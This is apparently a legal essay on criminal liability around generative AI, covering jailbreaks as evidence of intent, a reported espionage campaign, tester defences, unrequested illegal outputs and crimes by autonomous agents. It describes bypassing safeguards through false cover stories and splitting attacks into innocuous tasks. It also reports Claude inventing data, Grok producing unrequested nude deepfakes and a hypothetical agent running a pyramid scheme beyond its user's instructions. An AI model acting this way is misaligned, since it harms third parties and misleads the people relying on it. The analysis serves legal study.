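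A jailbreak is also weaker evidence of criminal intent when the filter blocks more harmless requests, because more innocent people then try to get round it. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users and ten of them want illegal material, nine of whom try a jailbreak. If 5% of the other 990 also try one, that adds about 50 harmless users, and only about 15% of the people who try a jailbreak want anything illegal. If the company then makes its filter so strict that 20% of harmless users try to get round it, the share falls to about 4%. These figures are invented, and a real jury would also know what the defendant asked for.

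### Four users

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for an email that will trick a bank's customers into revealing their passwords. The chatbot refuses, and he rewords the request six times. The changes he makes matter more than the number of attempts. If he ends up asking for an email that warns customers about such tricks, he has dropped the illegal element, and the later prompts help his defence. If he stops mentioning deception but still asks for a message that looks like the bank's and collects passwords, he has kept everything the fraud needs and removed only the words that revealed his purpose. That is strong evidence that he understood what was wrong with the request and still wanted the result.

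A user who pastes a template from the internet probably knows what it is for, since that is why he copied it. But he may not have read all of it or understand how it works. If he adds his own request for a fake nude of a colleague, that request shows what he wanted. If the illegal element came from the template instead, a prosecutor needs evidence that he had read that part or knew what it would do. The page where he found the template may provide that evidence, because a forum devoted to fake nudes describes its templates differently from a page of general chatbot tips. Wilful blindness could also apply if he strongly suspected what the template contained and avoided reading it for that reason, because the template, unlike the output, already exists when he pastes it.

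A safety researcher who tests whether an image model will produce CSAM knows that the model should refuse and that the content is illegal. She may also intend the output in the legal sense, even though she hopes the safeguard will hold, because she writes the prompt to find out whether she can make it fail. A good motive does not negate intent. She is therefore more exposed to liability than she appears when producing or possessing the material is itself the offence. She is less exposed when the offence requires a further aim. For example, a researcher who gets a model to write a fraudulent email and files it in a report does not intend to defraud anyone.

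Suppose a novelist asks for a murder scene, is refused because the filter reacts to the word "strangle", and tries again with a jailbreak. He knows that the system refuses the plain request, but he correctly believes that the scene is legal. His prompt may still resemble that of a murderer who pretends to be writing a novel. The details he asks for can help to tell them apart, since a thriller about a poisoning rarely needs the dose, the supplier and a way to avoid a blood test. A manuscript written before the conversation would be even better evidence.

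### A false cover story

Some users get past a safeguard by lying about who they are. In mid-September 2025 the AI company Anthropic detected hackers using its programming agent, Claude Code, to break into other organisations' computers. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases.

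The hackers told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own.

A real security tester could type the same words truthfully, because companies hire people to attack their networks. So the prosecution would have to prove the story false with evidence from outside the conversation, such as a statement from the target that it never hired the user. If proved, the lie is stronger evidence of intent than most jailbreaks, because someone who pretends to have a client's permission knows that permission matters and probably knows he doesn't have it. He can hardly claim later that he thought the intrusion was authorised.

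People also lie to chatbots for harmless reasons. A patient may claim to be a doctor, hoping for a franker answer. Similarly, when a defendant has lied to the police, English judges warn the jury that the lie can support the prosecution's case only if they reject innocent explanations for it, such as shame or panic.

The hackers' choices and approvals were the strongest evidence of their intent. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but humans picked the targets, approved the move from scouting a network to attacking it, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided which data to take. In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and writing code to exploit it, while a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack.

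Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check its results carefully. That would make it harder for them to claim they had not followed what the agent was doing. All of this comes from Anthropic's own account of its investigation, and a court would want the underlying logs.

### Is getting past a safeguard a crime in itself?

The US law that most plausibly covers jailbreaking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, or exceeds authorised access, and thereby obtains information. Kilovaty argues that some jailbreaks meet each part of this test because the user deliberately bypasses a safeguard built in code and obtains the model's output, which is information from the company's computer.

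Kilovaty compares jailbreaks with SQL injection, in which an attacker types commands into a website's form and the database behind it runs them. Both attacks use carefully written input to make a system do what its code normally prevents, and courts already treat SQL injection as illegal access.

The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. It asked whether the "gates" were up or down for that user. Kilovaty reads this as a test of technological barriers and treats a model's safeguard as one of the gates. But the Court left open whether a contract or policy can also close a gate. It also worried about making criminals of the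 millions of people who break workplace computer rules, so it is unlikely to welcome prosecutions for merely breaking a chatbot's terms of use.

It is also doubtful that a safeguard is a gate. A chatbot's customer may send it any prompt, and when the model itself does the refusing, it processes the prompt first. A jailbreak changes the answer but does not let the customer into a separate part of the computer. The Act defines exceeding authorised access in terms of information "in the computer" that the user is not entitled to obtain, and a recipe that the model composes after the prompt arrives was not stored in a file. Kilovaty replies that it makes little difference whether information was stored or generated on the spot. That is easier to accept when a jailbreak extracts something the company had stored, such as another customer's documents.

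Kilovaty also discusses the legal scholar Orin Kerr's view that bypassing code is a crime only if the code was a "real barrier" and not a "speed bump". Many safeguards are hard to classify. If a model refuses a request nine times and complies when the same request is made a tenth time, its safeguard looks more like a speed bump. Kilovaty concedes that the law may need a new approach for AI, based more on the user's state of mind and on what the model produced.

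*hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022) also makes the theory harder to apply. In that case, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied *Van Buren* to a company that had copied public LinkedIn profiles. The court concluded that the ban on access "without authorization" probably does not apply to web pages that anyone may visit. A chatbot open to the public without a login is in a similar position, unless a court treats the safeguard itself as a barrier to access.

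Even if Kilovaty is right, the Act would not cover someone who defeats the safeguards of a model on his own laptop, since he needs nobody's permission to use it. The English hacking offence, in the Computer Misuse Act 1990, has the same limit. It also concerns access to programs or data "held in" a computer, so it fits generated text no better.

A jailbreak template may also become illegal in England under section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images or for "facilitating" their creation. "Thing" includes a program, a service and "information in electronic form". Parliament was mainly concerned with specialised image models, but a prompt written to make an ordinary model produce such images arguably fits the definition too. A general-purpose jailbreak would not,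 because nobody made it for that use.

Under section 72, someone who possesses such a thing has a defence if he proves that he did not know what it was and had no cause to suspect it. He also has a defence if somebody sent it to him unasked and he did not keep it for an unreasonable time. The maximum sentence is five years. Ministers had not brought the offence into force by August 2026.

### Should it be a crime?

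In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, a paper mostly about AI agents that hire people to carry out parts of a crime, Krook (2026) proposes making it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's guardrails. Krook considers it straightforward to apply existing law to a user who jailbreaks an agent to commit a crime, because the user has both the act and the intent. The new offence would therefore matter most when prosecutors cannot prove that the user intended a crime.

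The argument for a jailbreaking offence is that even a developer with very good guardrails cannot stop every jailbreak. Governments can require developers to build safeguards, and Krook suggests that the offence would extend that standard of compliance to users. The main argument against it, also from Krook, is that it would place too heavy a burden on people who jailbreak models for research or other harmless purposes.

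A more basic objection is that the offence would be complete as soon as the user knowingly got past the safeguard, even if he did not yet intend any harm. A prosecutor would need to show only that the user expected a refusal, which is the easiest inference to draw, and could skip the two that separate a fraudster from a novelist. Private companies would also decide what was criminal. If a chatbot's owner banned sex scenes, a romance writer who got round the ban would commit a crime, even though requesting the same scene was legal before the ban.

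Criminal law punishes some early steps towards a crime, but usually with a safeguard for the innocent. In England, carrying a crowbar at night is an offence of "going equipped" only if the crowbar is for use in a burglary or theft. A guardrail offence could similarly require an intention to commit or help with a specified crime. It would then overlap heavily with the law of attempt, but it might still be useful where attempt does not apply, for instance when someone asks a model for help with a burglary and has done nothing else towards it.

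### Who may test a model lawfully?

People who test safeguards need protection that does not depend on a lack of intent, because a thorough tester may well intend to produce the illegal output. In Britain the problem is most serious with sexual images. The UK Government's *Crime and Policing Bill Supplementary Delegated Powers Memorandum*, dated November 2025, acknowledged that existing law either prevented companies from testing whether a model could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. As a result, developers could not find out when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

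The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* describes creating or possessing CSAM as illegal "in all contexts" and explains that most companies have had to rely on indirect and imperfect methods. The phrase "in all contexts" slightly overstates the law, because the Protection of Children Act 1978 has a defence for people who need to make such an image to prevent, detect or investigate crime. But Parliament did not write that defence with AI companies in mind, and a developer would take a considerable risk by relying on it.

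Since 29 June 2026, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has let ministers make regulations that create a defence for testers. A tester has the defence only once those regulations exist and the Secretary of State has authorised that tester. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations, but they do not vote on each authorisation. An academic who tests on her own initiative, however responsibly, gets no protection from section 111.

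The defence can cover testing whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, and testing whether the technology could be used to create it. The earlier version of the bill dealt only with CSAM image generators. The final list of offences in section 112 is wider and includes making indecent photographs of children, possessing extreme pornography, and creating or requesting fake intimate images of adults. It does not include terrorism or hacking offences, so the defence does not protect someone who tests whether a chatbot will write a bomb manual or break into a network.

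Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation and can withdraw it. The regulations may also make it a crime, punishable only by a fine, to breach a condition. A court could then treat an authorised tester who is careless in storing images differently from someone who collects them for pleasure.

AISI expects the government to authorise only "a small number" of organisations. The UK Government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* says the testers could include AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child abuse images online. AISI said it would work with the Home Office on rules to stop material from leaking and protect researchers' wellbeing.

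American testers have much less protection. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that some states, such as Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their laws against possessing CSAM, but a state exemption is no defence to a federal charge. Federal law gives a defence to someone who possesses fewer than three such images and promptly destroys or reports them. A systematic test would soon produce three or more, and the defence does not apply to producing them.

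Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn told Tech Policy Press that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs", unlike the people they are trying to stop. She wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour law that would let companies test their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. A Senate bill from John Cornyn and Andy Kim would instead protect companies that follow guidelines for removing abuse images from training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse from AI training*. But a model trained on clean data may still be able to generate CSAM, and a company cannot easily rule that out without testing.

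Researchers who test for other kinds of output face less legal risk, since text describing a crime is often lawful to possess. In 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That policy would help a researcher if courts accepted Kilovaty's argument and prosecutors regarded a jailbreak as a security test. But the policy is not a defence in court, and the department can withdraw it. It also does not cover charges under other laws, so it would not help someone whose test produced an illegal image.

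## Who is responsible when the model goes further than it was asked?

A user is usually guilty of creating something he did not ask for only if he knew it was likely, and a first-time user rarely knows that. English courts developed this rule in cases about web browsers, email and WhatsApp, and most of their reasoning also applies to generative models. That reasoning is harder to apply when the user asks for "more" by picking a menu option, because he may not be able to tell from its name what he will get.

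### A preset called "spicy"

The Verge's *Grok’s ‘spicy’ video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025) describes a test of Grok Imagine, xAI's new image and video tool, by the journalist Jess Weatherbed in August 2025. She typed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" and received more than 30 still images, several of which already showed Swift in revealing clothes. Weatherbed picked one of Swift in a silver skirt and halter top to turn into a video. She selected "Spicy" from four presets (the others were "Custom", "Normal" and "Fun") and confirmed her own year of birth. In the resulting video, Swift tore off her clothes and danced in a thong.

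This was Weatherbed's first attempt, and she had not asked for nudity. When she did ask for nude pictures, of Swift or of people in general, she got blank squares. The preset did not always undress Swift. In some clips she only swayed or gestured at her clothes, but in several others she ripped most of them off. When Weatherbed applied "Spicy" to pictures of children, it added only generic movement.

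English law did not yet punish anyone for creating such a clip. The government brought section 66E, the offence of creating fake intimate images, into force only after a later controversy over sexualised Grok images, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026). If a user repeated Weatherbed's steps today, prosecutors would have to prove that he meant to create an intimate image. His choice of the "spicy" preset shows that he wanted something suggestive, but the word does not name any act, and it appears in the same list as "Fun". Nudity was not virtually certain to follow, so a jury could not find intention on that basis and would have to be sure that he wanted nudity.

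The blank squares could help either side, depending on when the user saw them. If a user asks for nudes, gets blanks and then turns to "Spicy", he has probably found a way round the refusal, and his earlier prompts show what he wanted. But a user who has heard that the tool blocks nudity, and has never asked for any, could reasonably take "Spicy" to mean something tamer. He could also point to xAI's policy, which bans pornographic likenesses of people.

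Ars Technica's *Grok generates fake Taylor Swift nudes without being asked* (2025) suggests that it may be hard to get Grok to distinguish lawful requests for "spicy" content from illegal ones. A jury that knew only which preset the user chose would have the same difficulty. It would learn more from what he did after the first clip. If he chose the preset again for the same woman, he could no longer say that nudity had not occurred to him. Neither could a journalist who repeated the test to see how often Grok produced nudity, and she would have to prove that she had a reasonable excuse.

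### The man whose browser opened illegal pop-ups

The closest existing case is *R v Harrison*. Harrison regularly visited pornographic websites. Some of them automatically opened pop-ups, and some of these showed illegal photographs of children, which his computer saved to its hard drive. His lawyer argued that the people who designed the sites had made these images, since Harrison had only visited a page of lawful material. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument as contrary both to earlier cases and to the ordinary meaning of the word "make", according to the judgment quoted in SCL's *Pop–ups and Child Pornography* (2007).

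But Harrison was guilty only because of what he knew. The jury had to be sure he knew that pop-ups would open when he visited adult sites, which he admitted, and that the pop-ups on certain sites were likely to be illegal. Investigators could link some of the saved images to particular sites, and because he had used those sites before, the jury could conclude that he knew what to expect there.

Harrison's lawyer complained that the trial judge had blurred these two kinds of knowledge, and the appeal judges accepted that parts of the summing-up could have been clearer. The distinction is at least as important with a generative model. Anyone who has used an image model for a week knows that it adds things nobody requested, such as an extra person in the background or a sixth finger, but this is very different from knowing that the additions are likely to be illegal.

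The test that the judges applied to Harrison comes from the Court of Appeal's *Regina v Graham Westgarth Smith, Mike Jayson* (2002), which decided two appeals together. Smith had opened an email attachment containing indecent images of a girl. His lawyer warned that convicting him would make criminals of innocent people who open unsolicited emails. The judges replied that a person who opens an attachment is not guilty of making an image if he is unaware that it contains, or is likely to contain, an indecent image of a child. Smith was not in that position. The email indicated that he had posted a picture of the same girl to a newsgroup and that the sender was answering him. He thanked the sender and accepted an offer of more.

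Smith sent his replies after he had opened the attachment, but they still helped to show what he had expected to find in it. A user's reaction to an unrequested output can also help to show what the user expected. For example, asking "Why did you do that?" suggests surprise in a way that asking for "more like the third one" does not.

Jayson had browsed illegal images, which his software automatically stored in a cache, a temporary store of recently viewed pages. The judges held that he made an image each time he called one up on his screen, even if only for a second. The mental element required him to act deliberately and intentionally, knowing that the image "is, or is likely to be" an indecent image of a child.

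"Likely" is a lower standard than the practical certainty that the *Model Penal Code* requires for knowledge of a result, or the virtual certainty from which an English jury may find intention. In England, the same degree of foresight can therefore lead to different results depending on whom the image shows. A user who knows that a model will probably produce an illegal image of a child, and runs it anyway, has the mental state for making that image. But if the probable output is a fake nude of an adult colleague, the prosecution must prove that he intended it. The judges in *Smith and Jayson* did not say how likely the illegal image must be, so a jury would have to give the word its ordinary meaning.

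### When an unwanted image becomes a possession

A user who did not make an illegal image in the legal sense may still be guilty of possessing it, within limits set by three cases.

In *Atkins v Director of Public Prosecutions; Goodland v Director of Public Prosecutions* (2000), the prosecution did not prove that Dr Atkins knew about the cache in which his browser had stored images. The court held that he did not possess those images, and that "making" does not include unintentional copying. It compared him to someone carrying a bag with a gun in it, who commits no crime if he does not know he has the bag, but has no defence if he knows about the bag and not the gun. Image software can leave previews and discarded drafts in folders that an ordinary user never opens, and a user who does not know those files exist does not possess them.

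In the second case, police found 3,575 still images and 40 video files on the computers of Ross Porter, who worked in information technology. He had deleted many of them and emptied the recycle bin. The Court of Appeal held that a person no longer has custody or control of an image that he cannot retrieve. The jury should consider his skills and the software he owns, so an expert with recovery tools may still possess a deleted file when a beginner would not. The trial judge had not left this issue to the jury, and the Court of Appeal quashed both possession convictions. *Deleted data may not amount to possession*, by trewmte, a member of a computer forensics forum, reproduces the judgment at length.

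Cyprian Okoro received videos on WhatsApp that he said he had never requested. Police found one of them, an indecent video of a child, in a password-protected area of his phone. In *Cyprian Okoro (No 3) v R* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a person possesses an image if he can access it and knows that he has either the image or a group of images that includes it. The prosecution need not prove that he knew what it showed. Under this test, a user who saves Grok's whole feed of more than 30 pictures would possess every picture in it, including any that he has not looked at.

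That rule would be very harsh without defences. Section 160(2) of the *Criminal Justice Act 1988* provides three, and the defendant must prove one of them on the balance of probabilities:

- (a) he had a legitimate reason for having the image;
- (b) he had not seen it, and neither knew nor had any cause to suspect that it was indecent;
- (c) somebody sent it to him although neither he nor anyone acting for him had asked for it, and he got rid of it within a reasonable time.

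In *Regina v Collier* (2004), the Court of Appeal read defence (b) more widely than its wording suggests. The defendant had reason to know that some images he had not seen were indecent, but said he had no reason to think that they showed children. The court held that this would be a defence. A user who asks for lawful adult pornography and has not yet looked at the results can make the same argument.

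The defence is easy to lose, though, as *William & Ors v R* (2021) shows. Novlett Robyn Williams, then a senior police officer, received a child abuse video from her sister, who said she wanted it reported. Nobody suggested that Williams had any sexual interest in it, and there was no evidence that she had played it. But her phone had displayed the opening frame as a thumbnail for 12 seconds. She said she had not registered what it showed. The jury convicted her, and the Court of Appeal refused permission to appeal. Image generators often show results as a grid of thumbnails, so a user who scrolls past an illegal one may find it hard to prove that he never saw it.

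Someone who keeps an illegal output as proof that the product is faulty also takes a risk. In *Toure, R v* (2019), a woman received an abuse video, believed she had deleted it, found it a year later and sent it to friends to warn them that such abuse happened in Britain. The trial judge told the jury to decide whether that was her genuine reason and, if so, whether they themselves considered it legitimate. The Court of Appeal approved this direction. A user who saves an image to show the developer may be sincere, but a jury may still decide that the reason was not legitimate.

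Prosecutors can also avoid these defences by choosing a different charge. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Indecent and Prohibited Images of Children* says that they can prosecute realistic AI images in the same way as photographs, that section 160 charges are becoming rare and that "making" will often be more appropriate. It also says that receiving an image on social media, even unsolicited, can amount to making. Defence (c) does not apply to that charge, so a user who deletes the image at once can still be convicted if the prosecution proves he knew an illegal image was likely. That burden of proof gives him some protection, because under section 160 he has to prove his innocent explanation.

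### The American limit of three

US law also has a defence for people who act promptly. Section 2252A(d) of the federal criminal code, which PolicyRisk's *Title 18, §2252A* summarises, covers defendants who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed or reported them. It is more generous than the English defence in one respect, because the defendant does not have to show that the images were unrequested. In *Porter*, the judges noted that someone who asks for an indecent photograph and knowingly receives it commits the English offence even if he gets rid of it within a reasonable time.

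The limit of three suits a stray photograph much better than a model that produces images in batches. If three of the 30 images in a feed are illegal, the user loses the defence before he has done anything. He would then have to argue that he never knowingly possessed them, which is plausible for the first few seconds but less so afterwards. A defendant also loses a parallel defence, in Justia's *2020 US Code* (2020), if he lets anyone other than a law enforcement agency see the images. A user who emails one to the company's support team to get the fault fixed may therefore have given up his best protection.

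### The same prompt twice

Suppose a man in England runs an image model on his own computer and asks for lawful pornographic pictures of an imaginary adult woman. He has heard nothing bad about the model. It makes four pictures at a time and saves them in a folder.

1. *He submits the prompt.* One of the four pictures looks like an indecent photograph of a child. He has caused it to exist, so he has done the outward act of making it. He did not know that such an image was likely, so he is not guilty.

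2. *He has not opened the folder yet.* Under *Okoro* he already possesses all four pictures, because he knows they are there and can open them. He can rely on defence (b). He expected the pictures to be indecent, but like Collier he had no reason to suspect that one showed a child.

3. *He opens the folder and sees the picture.* His ignorance ends here, and defence (b) ends with it. He still isn't guilty of making the image, because his knowledge came too late. Whether he is guilty of possessing it depends on what he does next.

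4. *He deletes the picture and empties the recycle bin.* Under *Porter* he stops possessing it, unless he has the skill and the software to get it back. For the short time between seeing and deleting it he needs defence (c), whose wording fits badly, because nobody "sent" him a picture that his own computer made. He also requested a picture, although not this one. A court would probably find a way to protect him. The judges in *Porter* took defence (c) to show that Parliament did not want to punish people who come into possession of images inadvertently and get rid of them within a reasonable time. He could also argue that needing a moment to delete something is a legitimate reason for having it.

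5. *Alternatively, he keeps it.* If he leaves the picture where it is, he is guilty of possession once a reasonable time has passed, and the maximum sentence is five years. If he copies it to another folder, he makes a new image, this time knowing exactly what it shows. The maximum for making is ten years. Opening the file again to look at it may also count as making, because Smith and Jayson made images simply by displaying them.

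6. *He submits the same prompt again.* He now knows that it can produce an illegal image. The prosecution must prove that he knew another one was likely, and a single bad result may or may not be enough.

How much the defendant has learned by the sixth step depends on how many images he has seen. Suppose a statistician knows nothing else about the model and starts by treating every possible rate of illegal images as equally likely. If exactly one of the first four images was illegal, she would put the chance of at least one more in the next four at about 72%. If it was one of the first 200, she would put that chance at about 4%. The jury has to decide what the defendant believed, and he may honestly have thought that the first illegal image was a fluke. That belief is a defence to a charge of making the image, even if it was careless.

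His other choices make the belief more or less credible. If he deleted the first picture and added words to the prompt to exclude young-looking people, he was evidently trying to avoid a repeat. If he saved the first picture and ran the prompt unchanged, a jury could infer that he was hoping for another. If he was, he intended the result, even though the odds were only 4%.

Other legal systems would judge intent at the sixth step differently. Under the *Model Penal Code*'s definition, a 72% chance is not practical certainty, so an American prosecutor might have to prove that the user wanted the second image, or charge him with keeping it instead. A German court would find conditional intent if he saw another illegal image as possible and accepted it, even if the chance was only 4%.

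### How far does the pop-up comparison go?

A user's position is worse when a model creates a new image than when a pop-up displays an existing photograph, so this difference is not a good objection to using *Harrison*. In *Smith and Jayson*, the judges relied on a dictionary definition of "make" as causing something to exist, and had to explain why displaying an old photograph on a new screen met it. Generating a new picture clearly meets that definition. The law also covers "pseudo-photographs", images that only appear to be photographs, so the prosecution does not need to find an original.

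The novelty of the output does make knowledge harder to prove. Investigators linked Harrison's images to particular websites, and a website that showed illegal pop-ups last week may well do so again. A model, however, has no fixed stock of pictures, and its makers may replace it overnight with a version that behaves differently. A user who got illegal output in March can therefore say that he thought the problem was fixed by April.

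A second objection is that ordinary users have no idea how often a model escalates. This is a good answer to the charge for a first-time user, and *Harrison* already allows for it. The judges asked whether Harrison knew that illegal images were likely on certain sites, not whether he knew a percentage, and his own past use was enough evidence. A user can likewise learn about a model from past use, a warning on the download page, or a forum where people recommend it for the kind of output he says surprised him. If he suspects the truth about a finished batch and avoids looking for that reason, wilful blindness may apply. *Harrison* does not cover illegal output that stays rare however often the user runs the model. Somebody who knows that one picture in ten thousand is illegal, and makes a dozen, does not know that an illegal picture is likely.

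The third objection is that it seems unfair to blame the user when a company designed its product to go further than the user asks. Clare McGlynn, a law professor who helped to draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC that Grok's undressing of Swift was misogyny "by design", according to Firstpost. But somebody designed Harrison's pop-ups too, and that made no difference to his guilt. The design matters because it affects what the user expects. Everyone who selects a preset knows what to expect if the company advertises it as one that undresses people. If the company hides the behaviour behind a vague label, the user may be innocent while the people who chose the label are not.

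Nothing in *Harrison* prevents a court from holding both the user and the designer responsible. The judges rejected the idea that the designer made the images instead of the user, and they did not have to decide whether the designer was guilty as well. Section 99 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 has since added an offence of making, adapting or supplying a thing for use as a generator of fake intimate images. The new offence would not excuse a user who knew what the generator did.

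### Conversations that escalate turn by turn

A chat can reach illegal content without the user clearly asking for it in any single message. Each reply becomes part of the input for the next, so a slightly darker reply makes the next one more likely to be darker still, even if the user only types "go on".

The trial judge in Jayson's case described something similar in web browsing. Jayson had chosen, in order, a category, a club, a page of titles, a page of thumbnails and a picture. In a passage the Court of Appeal quoted, the judge said the process might begin as "a rather general exploration" and that the user's intention became clearer with each selection. By the time he clicked on a thumbnail, he knew exactly which picture would appear.

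A jury could read a chat log in the same way and look for the point at which the user must have known what the next reply would contain. But Jayson did all of the narrowing himself, by choosing from labelled options, whereas in a chat the model may narrow the subject. If it offers to add a more explicit scene and the user answers "yes", the meaning of his answer depends on the offer, so a prosecutor should quote both. "Go on" is weak evidence after a lawful reply, but it comes close to a direct request after an illegal reply that the user has read. If the user writes "leave that out" and the model produces more of it anyway, his message is good evidence for the defence.

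Unrequested text also carries less legal risk for the user than an unrequested image, because most text is lawful to possess. One exception in England is an item containing advice about sexually abusing children. The Crown Prosecution Service lists defences to that offence which closely follow those in section 160, including one for a person who received the item unrequested and did not keep it for an unreasonable time. Many chatbots save conversations automatically, so a user who knows this and wants to rely on that defence should delete the conversation instead of just closing the window.

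For most other text, the crime lies in what the user does with it. Suppose a landlord asks a chatbot for a firm letter to a tenant who owes rent, and the draft includes a threat to have the tenant beaten up. The landlord commits no offence by receiving the draft. If he reads it and sends it, he has adopted the threat and may be guilty of blackmail, and it is no defence that the chatbot wrote it. If he sends it without reading it, he has been careless, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he meant to threaten anybody. If he then learns what the letter said and writes again to ask whether the tenant has "thought about it", he is relying on the threat, and the second message could be blackmail even if the first was not.

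## Who has the guilty mind when an agent breaks the law to reach a lawful goal?

Often nobody has a guilty mind. An agent can take hundreds of steps that its user never sees. If one of them is a serious crime, the user is usually guilty only if he intended it, knew it would happen or, for some offences, consciously took the risk. Someone who has already seen an agent break the law will find it harder to deny knowing the risk, and several leading AI companies have been in that situation since the summer of 2026.

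### "Make me lots of money"

Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and leaves it to work. The agent sets up a pyramid scheme, an illegal business that pays its members mainly for recruiting more members. It draws up a plan and accounts, then hires people on the freelance site Fiverr to register a company and organise meetings. Within weeks the scheme is running, with its own fringe religion that the model wrote to inspire followers, and the user is shocked when they come back.

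In Krook's analysis, possibly nobody is guilty. The user did not intend a crime, the developer did not foresee what the agent would do, and the agent is not a legal person. The people it hired are guilty only if they knew what they were taking part in, and the agent may have given each of them a harmless-looking piece of the work.

Krook assesses the liability of four parties in each of five scenarios. Of the 20 outcomes, Krook finds the party clearly liable in one, possibly liable in ten, depending on what the party knew, intended or neglected, and not liable in nine. The count of nine makes the liability gap look wider than it is, because five of those outcomes concern the agent itself.

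Krook's table also lists the user's mental state as "None", which oversimplifies it. The user had no criminal purpose, since he wanted money and there are many lawful ways to make it. For the same reason, he was not practically certain that the agent would choose an unlawful way. But if he had written "legally, if you can", a prosecutor could argue that he meant the agent to break the law if lawful methods failed. The *Model Penal Code* generally treats such a conditional purpose as purpose.

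Whether the user was reckless depends on what he knew about the agent. Someone who has read that an agent tends to cut corners, and gives it his credit card anyway, may be consciously disregarding a substantial risk. But recklessness is not enough for every offence, and negligence is enough for even fewer serious crimes. American prosecutors, for example, usually charge pyramid schemes as fraud, which requires an intent to defraud.

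A British prosecutor might not need to prove any of these. UK consumer law bans running a pyramid scheme aimed at consumers, and the offence does not require intention. A trader has a defence if the cause was beyond his control and he took all reasonable precautions. Krook's user told an agent with a credit card to make money and then ignored it for weeks, so would struggle to establish that defence.

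Krook's story stops when the user finds out, but the user's legal position is much worse from then on. If he leaves the scheme running for the money, he is knowingly operating it. In *R v Miller* (1983), a squatter fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering, and went back to sleep in another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson, because someone who accidentally creates a danger must take reasonable steps to deal with it once aware of it. Coco similarly argues that a user with a duty to stop an AI system can be a perpetrator by omission if he realises what it is doing and deliberately lets it continue.

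### A partner who goes beyond the plan

Replacing a person with a machine helps the user less than it may seem. If a businessman tells a human employee to make him lots of money, and the employee secretly starts a pyramid scheme, the employee is guilty of fraud and the businessman isn't. When an AI agent does the same work, the businessman still isn't guilty, but there is no employee to convict.

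The law is harsher on people who plan one crime with a partner who then commits another. Some American states apply a rule of "natural and probable consequences", under which someone who helps with a crime is also guilty of further crimes that naturally follow from it. In *People v. Luparello* (1986), a Californian asked friends to do whatever it took to get information about his former lover from a man who knew her. One of the friends shot the man dead. An appeal court upheld Luparello's murder conviction without requiring proof that he wanted anyone killed. California has since abolished the rule for murder.

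Federal courts have a similar rule for conspirators. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld Daniel Pinkerton's convictions for liquor tax offences that his brother Walter had committed, some of them while Daniel was in prison. The brothers had agreed to break those laws, and a conspirator is liable for the reasonably foreseeable crimes that his partners commit to further the plan. The *Model Penal Code* adopts neither rule. Under either one, a court can convict someone of a serious intentional crime because he should have foreseen it, a standard close to negligence.

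Krook writes that a user whose agent commits a larger crime of the same kind is liable if he foresaw it as possible, and cites *Chan Wing-siu v The Queen*, a 1984 Privy Council decision. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court replaced that foresight test in English law. Jogee had shouted encouragement while his friend confronted a man, whom the friend then stabbed to death. The court held that foreseeing a partner's crime is only evidence from which a jury may infer that the defendant intended to assist or encourage it. That intent can be conditional, as when bank robbers hope not to fire their guns but intend to use them if they meet resistance.

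All these rules make one person answer for another person's crime, and software cannot be that other person, just as it cannot be in solicitation and conspiracy. The international doctrine of "joint criminal enterprise" can cover foreseeable crimes outside a common plan, but Coco makes the same objection to using it when a machine did everything outside the plan. Prosecutors can still charge the user directly if he has the mental state the offence requires, because an AI system, in Coco's words, "is an instrument".

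Suppose a man tells an AI agent to steal a rival's customer list, and the agent also wipes the rival's database. If he had hired a human hacker in the United States, he could be guilty of the damage under *Pinkerton* because it was foreseeable. Because he used an AI agent instead, prosecutors would charge him with causing the damage himself. He would probably be convicted, since hacking law requires little or no fault for damage once someone has deliberately broken in. But if the agent's extra crime were one that requires intent, he might well avoid conviction for it.

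If the agent hires a person who realises what the agent is doing and continues, the older rules apply again, and that person can be guilty as a principal. But in England the user is an accessory only if he intended to encourage the crime, and he can hardly have intended to encourage someone he didn't know the agent had hired.

### Do people give vague orders on purpose?

Some people give vague instructions because they want a dishonest result without having to ask for it. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a dice game. Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. An honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting a six every time paid 60.

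In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a simple program in one of three ways: writing a rule for each roll, choosing example data to train the program on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

| How the participant reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | about 95% |
| By writing explicit rules | about 75% |
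| By choosing training data | about 50% |
| By setting a goal on the dial | about 15% |

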